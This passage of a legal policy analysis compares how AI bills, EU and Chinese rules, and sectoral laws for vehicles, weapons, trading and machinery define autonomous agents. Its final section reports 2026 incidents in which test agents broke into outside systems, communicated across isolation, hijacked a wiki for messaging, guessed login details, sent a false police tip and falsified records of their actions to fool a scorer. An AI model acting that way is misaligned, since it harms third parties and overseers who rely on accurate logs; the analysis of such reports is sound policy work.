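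This measures who has authority over each decision, so it can apply to both weak and strong agents. The developer would probably have to sort the decisions in advance, and a regulator could check the agent's logs to see whether the user had approved a payment.

Decisions are harder to sort when small ones add up, as when an agent makes forty purchases that are each too small to need approval. An agent allowed to delete temporary files might treat a folder of contracts as temporary. The Opinions also place sectors in different tiers, so an agent's field matters as well as the kind of decision.

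Secondary accounts disagree about whether the Opinions bind companies. The form of the Opinions suggests that they don't, at least by themselves. China's legislation consists of laws, regulations and rules, whereas government bodies normally use "opinions" to set out policy. A company that ignored the Opinions would usually face a penalty only if it had also broken a binding rule. They may still influence companies, because such documents often indicate what regulators will require later.

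In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act applies when an agent is authorised to act for a user. Authorisation is much easier to establish than capability. A company that offers a shopping agent knows whether a customer has connected a payment card and can show a regulator the record. The Act also covers both weak and strong agents, since a customer can authorise either.

Authorisation works less well as a trigger when an agent has no user separate from its developer. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers for testing or research is arguably the user, but a law written with customers in mind may not treat it as one. Agency-related harm also often occurs when an agent goes beyond what it was authorised to do. The agent in the first section that broke into a supplier's server had permission only to test its owner's website. An authorisation trigger could cover that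 agent because it had that permission, provided the law's duties extend to what the agent does beyond it.

### The precursor characteristics in S. 5493

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers much more powerful systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

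The first definition combines capability with generality. Its wording on easy modification might cover a model that needs only a better scaffold. The second is closer to a definition of agency because it requires the system to be able to carry out its plan as well as make it.

The bill also bans systems that have not reached either level. According to the magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Of those in the table, Reason describes the first two and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the next three. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Sanders's office used that example when it announced the bill, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders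 Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

| Capacity | Does the system itself have to act? |
|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Yes to automate it, but advice alone might accelerate it |
| Get around restrictions to hack into computers | Usually |
| Help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | No, a person can use its answers |
| Deceive humans | No, one false message may be enough |
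| Modify its own functions | Yes |
| Subvert shutdown commands (probably the sixth) | Yes |

The list mixes agency-related risk with misuse. It doesn't depend on generality, so it would cover the narrow hacking model that might fall outside the EU's systemic-risk tier. It could also cover a protein-design model, if someone showed that it helps with biological weapons. But it wouldn't cover a weak agent with permission to delete a hospital's records unless the agent also had one of the six capacities.

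Reason objects mainly that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both capabilities are on the bill's list. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, where METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. But the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, regardless of how much it speeds up the work.

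The sponsors don't appear to have answered this objection directly. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that AI could still bring benefits such as medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The summary by Sanders and Casar suggests a partial answer, which is that a developer might be able to keep a model after removing the banned capability. Under the summary, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction only of superintelligence itself. The sponsors may also not see this as a flaw in the bill, since they cite current models' abilities as a reason to act.

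Some capacities on the list would be difficult to remove. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie if asked, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly all of them. A ban on models that deceive people without being asked would be narrower and would track agency-related risk more closely, but it would require tests of how a model tends to behave.

The list's effect would depend heavily on who applied it. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, to monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.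 Because the ban includes possession, someone who downloaded an open-weight model with a listed capacity might also be at risk of penalties.

A crude test is hard to defend when the penalty is prison. This is substantive regulation in Casper and colleagues' terms, so a false positive would do far more harm than it would in California's inventory. After the midterm elections, Casar called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to S. 5493. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and doesn't define it.

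### Autonomy as a finding and as a fear

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, uses separate criteria for which developers it covers and what its tests look for. A federal programme would test advanced systems, partly for signs of superintelligence, which the bill defines in part as the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers that deployed an advanced system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

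The bill defines advanced systems only by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change that definition only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme could therefore find that a large model is dangerously autonomous, but it would not test a distilled model below the threshold, even one that can work unaided for just as long.

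*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Representative Brad Sherman of California, presents a bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than a tool in human hands. The contrast is the same as that between agency-related risk and misuse, but in more alarming language.

Sherman's 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have extended a definition in a longer bill to any AI process that "may possess" one of several properties, including the capability to cause widespread loss of human control, indicators of self-awareness and indicators of ambition. One indicator of self-awareness is the capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time. A factory robot that tracks the position of its own arm arguably has that capacity. A dangerous agent, such as one that deletes a company's files, might show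 no sign of self-awareness.

In the table, a "weak" agent is one that is poor at difficult tasks, whatever permissions it has. The instruments that most clearly cover weak agents impose light duties or, in China's case, probably none that are binding on their own. The heaviest penalties, in S. 5493, depend on dangerous capacities that a weak agent may lack and a system without autonomy may have.

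| Instrument | What it measures | Who measures it | Which agents it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Any independence from people, plus inference | Provider | Weak and strong, with no minimum level |
| California SB 1106 (held in committee) | Pursuing goals, adjusting to results and acting | State agencies, for their own systems | Weak and strong |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Who has authority over each decision | Probably the developer | Weak and strong |
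| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Authorisation to act for a user | Probably the company offering the agent | Weak and strong |
| S. 5493 (bill) | Superintelligence or any of six capacities | New federal department | Mostly strong, along with some systems that aren't agents |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Training compute, followed by tests that include autonomy | Developer for compute, federal programme for the tests | Only those whose models exceed 10^26 operations |

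## Sectoral rules for vehicles, weapons, trading and machinery

Older rules for road vehicles, weapons, financial trading and machinery are stricter than the AI laws and bills that cover weak agents, and they apply to some very simple systems. Each applies when a machine performs a particular function, such as driving a car or choosing a target, with little or no help from a person. None depends on training compute or generality.

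### Road vehicles

Most of the vocabulary for automated driving comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. It starts with the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to the road. Choosing a destination or route is not part of the task. The standard's six levels describe how a person and a system divide this task.

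| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't cope | Where the system can drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | Person does one, system does the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
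| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could |

The limited conditions are the system's operational design domain, which includes the roads, speeds, weather and times of day it is designed for. A motorway feature might work only in dry weather and below 100 km/h, and a robotaxi only in the parts of a city that its owner has mapped. At level 4, a system that fails or is about to leave its domain has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

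The levels do not measure how capable a system is. A shuttle that drives slowly around a business park on a fixed route can be at level 4, while a far more capable system that can drive across a whole city is at level 2 if its driver has to watch the road the whole time.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the six levels with a single "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Driver assistance that lets people take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road should therefore fail the test, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

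A vehicle passes or fails for particular locations and circumstances, so the same car could pass for motorways and fail for towns. Its authorisation must list these locations and circumstances, which makes the operational design domain a legal limit. The government must also publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has separate rules for handling problems on journeys with and without a "user-in-charge". Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that some features drive for only part of a journey and need a user-in-charge. If such a feature can require this person to take over, it must give enough warning, keep driving safely in the meantime, and respond safely if the person never takes over. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act allows the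 government to license operators, who would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body generally responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the test's standard. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing. According to another law firm's guide, CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the driver is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the feature is on, and insurers cover other road users' losses. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement after a single traffic infraction, and nobody has to measure how capable the software is.

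These provisions have not yet been tested. The part of the Act that contains them was not in force in May 2026, and the government is aiming for 2027, according to Carrilho (2026).

International rules have moved faster. On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two regulations because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards. In some countries an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while in others, such as the United States, manufacturers certify their own. The regulation for countries that require approval, No. 185, covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to UNECE (2026).

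The UN definition covers hardware and software that can continuously perform "the entire Dynamic Driving Task", as quoted in *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the regulation for the second group requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after release. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely.

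The manufacturer defines the domain and has to show that the system can handle what happens inside it, so regulators don't have to foresee every situation a car might meet. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but cautions that they are only a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

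### Weapons

U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revised a 2012 directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and call off an attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a single target or a particular group of targets. A missile that an operator sends against one formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, even if the missile picks which tank to hit. A drone meant to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class of target.

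Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon can finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will otherwise end the attack or get more input from the operator. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval.

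Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, though the directive's general rules on testing and human judgement still apply to them. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as missiles. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, is one example. It is an autonomous weapon under the directive because it finds and fires at its targets by itself, even though it is neither general-purpose nor advanced AI.

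The directive does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*), although people often say it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The test for autonomy therefore determines how much review a weapon gets, and does not ban any weapon.

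The review's practical effect is unclear. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or every weapon that did had received a waiver, though Pentagon statements at the time were ambiguous. The deputy secretary can grant waivers for urgent military need. The later *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying Congress of these waivers.

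The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it gives few clues about the definitions.

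Most of the argument about the update concerns software that chooses targets without firing at them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should treat software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Under the 2023 text, a program that ranks a thousand targets doesn't make a weapon autonomous if an operator selects from the list, even if the operator spends only seconds on each.

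The directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", whether or not they are autonomous. A military hacking agent that chose which computers to attack would therefore not need senior review under this policy, although it might resemble today's AI agents more closely than any drone does.

### Algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading by whether a computer algorithm sets the terms of an order. The definition covers trading in which the algorithm automatically determines details such as whether to place an order, when, at what price and for what quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". It excludes systems that only pass orders on to an exchange without setting any of their terms.

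The word "limited" prevents a firm from avoiding the duties by having someone glance at a screen. Delegated Regulation 2017/565 adds that an automated system meets the condition if it makes decisions at any stage of creating or executing orders, even if people set its parameters in advance. Trading with a program whose only rule is to sell 1,000 shares if the price drops 2% below the morning's high is algorithmic trading, as is trading with a large neural network that predicts prices.

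Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to test an algorithm away from the live market and to have a person designated by senior management authorise its use. Before the algorithm starts, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments it can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many trading venues it can use.

While the algorithm runs, the firm must block orders outside its price and size limits, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue.

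An American case from 2012 shows why such crude controls are useful. Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm, updated its order-routing software but missed one of eight servers, where obsolete code began running again. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

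Knight's software was not intelligent in any sense used in AI law. Tests of generality, training compute or ability to complete long tasks would all have missed it. But a limit on repeated executions would probably have stopped it within seconds, because such a limit works without anyone knowing why the software is malfunctioning.

### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Two of the regulation's provisions concern machines that learn or move by themselves.

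The first covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes close. An outside body has to assess such a system before sale, whereas for most machines the manufacturer can do the assessment. (The AI Act deals separately with safety components, through its high-risk category.)

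The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a model that learned from data before sale but stays fixed afterwards. If it covers only learning in use, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model, even if the model is bad at recognising people.

The second covers mobile machines with an autonomous mode, in which they can travel and work without constant attention from an operator. Such a machine must either stay in an area enclosed by guards or other protective devices, or be able to detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to remotely receive information and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. A warehouse cart that follows a strip of tape on the floor needs these protections as much as a robot that plans its own route, because either could run someone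 over.

For self-evolving machines designed to work with varying levels of autonomy, the Machinery Regulation also requires control systems that keep the machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The AI Act's definition of an AI system contains almost the same phrase about autonomy, which excludes hardly anything there, but the regulation pairs it with a limit that an inspector can check.

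### A function, its limits, a fallback and someone responsible

The four sets of rules come from very different fields, but they divide the problem in much the same way.

| Rule | Function the machine takes over | Limits | Fallback | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Driving, with nobody monitoring | Authorised locations and circumstances | Hand over to a person, or cope safely if nobody responds | Authorised self-driving entity, and a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge |
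| US Directive 3000.09 | Selecting and engaging targets | Time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions | End the attack or get more input | Commanders and operators, after senior officials approve the weapon |
| MiFID II | Setting the terms of orders | Price, value, number of orders, positions and venues | Cancel unexecuted orders | Investment firm |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Travelling and working without constant attention | Guarded area or detection of people; defined task for self-evolving machines | Stop or move to a safe position | Mainly the manufacturer |

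Autonomy works better as a trigger in sectoral rules than in general AI definitions because legislators have already chosen a function that can do damage. A law that measured autonomy alone would cover even Feng and colleagues' harmless calculator agent. A self-driving lorry, by contrast, can kill people whether its software is advanced or crude. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the choice of function accounts for efficacy, the power to change the surroundings, so the law can use autonomy to determine whether the duties apply.

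Another advantage of the triggers is that a company can usually tell in advance whether they apply. A carmaker, for example, knows whether it expects the driver to watch the road.

One weakness of relying on who performs the function is that the person may do little of it in practice. A level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road, but people find it hard to concentrate on a system that rarely makes mistakes. The UK test depends on whether someone is monitoring the car, so a manufacturer can stay out of the authorisation scheme by leaving the monitoring to the driver. The weapons directive has the same weakness when an operator approves targets from a machine's list. MiFID II mostly avoids it because a firm has the duties whenever the algorithm sets the terms of orders with little human involvement.

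### Agents with open-ended tasks

A general-purpose agent can already fall under a sectoral rule when it takes over a function the rule covers. If an investment firm lets an agent decide when to buy and sell shares, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading, whichever model the agent runs on. But the duties mostly fall on investment firms and members of trading venues, so someone who connects the same agent to a personal brokerage account wouldn't normally have to test it or give it a kill switch.

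Legislators could write similar rules for the functions that make agents dangerous, such as spending money, deleting data, logging in to other people's computers or publishing under somebody's name. The software around a model has to carry out each of these actions, so it can record and block them. Such rules would cover a weak agent with a payment card as readily as a strong one. Agents that can run code are harder to cover this way, because they can perform most of these functions without a separate tool for each. A rule for them would have to treat running code outside a sealed environment as a separate function, which would cover a great many programming assistants.

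The operating domain is harder to transfer to general-purpose agents. A carmaker can specify motorways in dry weather because the system always does the same job. An agent that can both book a holiday and repair a database has no such list of conditions, and its developer may not know about either task. A list broad enough for both would restrict very little. The Machinery Regulation's "defined task" would be hard to apply to a household robot for the same reason, since the robot is meant to do whatever its owner wants.

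Directive 3000.09 avoids part of this problem by requiring that a weapon be able to keep to time and area limits that match the commander's intentions for each attack, rather than fixing those limits in advance. A similar rule could require an agent's user to set a budget, a deadline, and a list of accounts and folders before each task, and the agent to stop and ask when it reaches a limit. Software outside the model would have to enforce the limits.

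Trading law offers a second approach, which is to limit a system's output instead of describing the conditions it works in. An agent that may spend up to €100 per order on office supplies could still spend €2,000 in a day by making forty purchases of €50. A daily limit of €1,000 would stop it after the twentieth. Limits on totals would also help with schemes like China's, which sort individual decisions by who may make them.

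This works well for money and less well for most other things an agent does. Every order in a share market has a price and a quantity, so a firm can add orders up and compare them, but emails and file deletions have no common unit. An agent could stay within a limit of 20 emails a day and still do damage by sending a confidential contract to the wrong company in one of them.

Vehicle rules also offer little guidance on how an open-ended agent should plan, because the driving task they regulate excludes choosing the destination and the route. People usually choose at least the destination. An open-ended agent is given a goal, such as lowering costs, but decides for itself how to reach it, and it may choose a way that its user would have rejected. The delivery company's agent that postponed the brake repairs would have been within its budget and its permissions.

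Fallbacks from vehicle and trading rules transfer only partly to AI agents. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop somewhere, though stopping in a live traffic lane can be dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable. The kill switch in trading law cancels only orders that haven't gone through yet, and an agent's deleted files and sent messages are more like completed trades. A useful fallback for agents would have to include a way to stop and ways to undo actions, such as backups and delayed sending. It would also have to cover any other agents or programs the agent had started.

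The UK's authorised self-driving entity is easier to copy for AI agents, because a similar rule would not need a defined operating domain. An agent's model, scaffold and permissions may come from three different companies, each of which can blame the others after an accident. A law could require one of them to accept responsibility for the whole system before anyone uses it, and to show that it could pay for any damage. This would be hard to apply when a hobbyist combines a free scaffold with a downloaded model, because the only person who could accept responsibility may be the one running it.

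Vehicle regulators can also compare a system with "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that has no single equivalent for AI agents. The standard is demanding, but driving is one job with decades of accident records, so a manufacturer can collect evidence that its system meets it. An agent with open-ended tasks would have to be compared with a careful and competent bookkeeper, programmer or travel agent, depending on the task. Even for driving, twelve years passed between the first edition of SAE's levels and the UN's rules for fully autonomous systems.

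## What the 2026 agent incidents show about the triggers

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real companies' computers or interfered with real websites, mostly during tests. Nobody had meant the agents to touch those systems, so the incidents are cases of agency-related risk. They can show whether the triggers covered the models involved, and whether the resulting duties covered what the agents did.

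### The known cases

OpenAI has the most known cases. In May its agents infiltrated RubyGems, a public library of software packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role in September, after outside researchers traced the attack to its agents (Willison, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026).

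Outside researchers also found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts in two months.

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, and others on an unreleased internal model.

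An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the government.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam.

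Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an outside lab's test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google said the model had guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

These are only the cases that somebody noticed and made public. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every case. Outsiders don't know how many tests each company ran, so they can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than its rivals'. OpenAI may have more known cases partly because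 outside researchers went looking for traces of its agents.

The cases also can't show that large models are more dangerous than small ones. These companies have good reason to test their most powerful models hardest, sometimes with safeguards switched off, while a small business is unlikely to publish a report when its cheap agent deletes the wrong folder.

### The triggers applied to each case

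None of the four companies appears to have published the training compute of the models involved. Their leading models are almost certainly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It's harder to say which are above the states' 10^26 threshold, since only a handful of models had reached that level by July. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* treats GPT-5.6 Sol as a systemic-risk model because of its size and technical advances, but finds no public summary of its training data. Haiku 4.5 could be below both thresholds.

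All the models are almost certainly general-purpose, Haiku 4.5 included, but that category's basic duties don't deal with what an agent does.

None of the agents was used for a purpose on the EU's high-risk list. Testing a model's hacking skills isn't on it, and neither is gathering public information, which OpenAI said the RubyGems agents were doing. The list includes some police uses, but sending the police a tip doesn't mean a system is intended for police work. In any case, the duties for listed uses don't start until December 2027.

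| Case | Training compute | Duties that may have applied at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Undisclosed | EU incident report, which OpenAI didn't file |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Undisclosed | EU incident report, which OpenAI filed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Undisclosed, probably above 10^25 | EU safety duties, disputed for the unreleased model; California incident report, probably not required |
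| Anthropic, Google and Meta hacking tests | Undisclosed, probably above 10^25 for the leading models | EU safety duties if the model was on the market; California incident report, probably not required |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the police tip | Undisclosed, possibly below both thresholds | EU documentation duties; safety duties only if the model is in the systemic-risk tier |

If Haiku 4.5 is below the 10^26 compute threshold, California's incident-reporting duty wouldn't have applied even if the police had believed the false tip and arrested somebody, because the duty covers only frontier models. In the Hugging Face case, the category may have included the models while the duty's definition of an incident excluded what they did. Lowering the compute threshold could address the first problem, but the second would need a broader definition of an incident.

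### Whether the category reached the model

The hardest question about the EU AI Act is whether it covers a model that a company tests or uses but never releases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. It also exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The first exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

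Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already set out an argument that the Act covers much internal use:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which can include supplying the system for its own use in the EU.
2. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually needs tools and permissions, so the company builds it into a system.
3. Under recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

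Pistillo argues, by analogy with EU chemicals law, that the scientific exemption excludes research aimed at developing products. But he accepts that testing a model before a company starts using it internally is probably exempt. On this reading, whether the exemption applies depends largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the internal model for their own work when it attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could also argue that any such use took place in California, not in the EU.

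The European Commission told Soares that providers' safety duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) gives this some support, since it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. But this settles only when the duties begin for a model that the Act covers. Pistillo treats whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company as a separate question.

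The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing, "might constitute market placement" and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

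Lagodinsky's complaint is fair, because a company needs to know before a test whether it has safety duties. Uuk's argument concerns what the Act should achieve, and a court would still have to reconcile it with the testing exemption. The Commission's power to withdraw or recall a model would be of little use against one that was never on the market.

The US state laws mostly avoid this problem because they are triggered by training rather than release. If OpenAI's internal model took more than 10^26 operations to train, it was a frontier model under California law before anyone outside the company could use it. California also expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

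The states still make less information public about unreleased models, because developers publish a report on a model only when they release it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that governments should see more of what companies do with these models. They also object that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use.

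### Whether the duty reached the conduct

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which New York and Illinois define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and they found that none of the three applied. The fourth category has three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
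- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR found in August that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. These findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they weren't subverting its monitoring.

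The second condition is easier to meet, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Fischer and Presta concluded in late November that no incident had yet clearly met the definition.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public, which a developer may not know until somebody has investigated. The objection is strong when a definition triggers only a short report, because an unnecessary report is a small burden.

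The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025). A break-in that does little lasting damage doesn't clearly fit. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add cybersecurity breaches. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report such breaches.

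In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when.

OpenAI filed no official report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have had a duty to report in May, although providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. The Commission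 could not enforce the duty until August 2026, when its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

A reporting duty also depends on the company noticing an incident. Outsiders exposed the wiki and RubyGems cases, and according to the California complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. Uuk reports that the Commission still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been when it questioned them in November, four months after OpenAI's first public disclosure.

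### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which depends on training compute, generality or autonomy. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, though an unfair competition claim can rely on breaches of other laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and misled people with its promises about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

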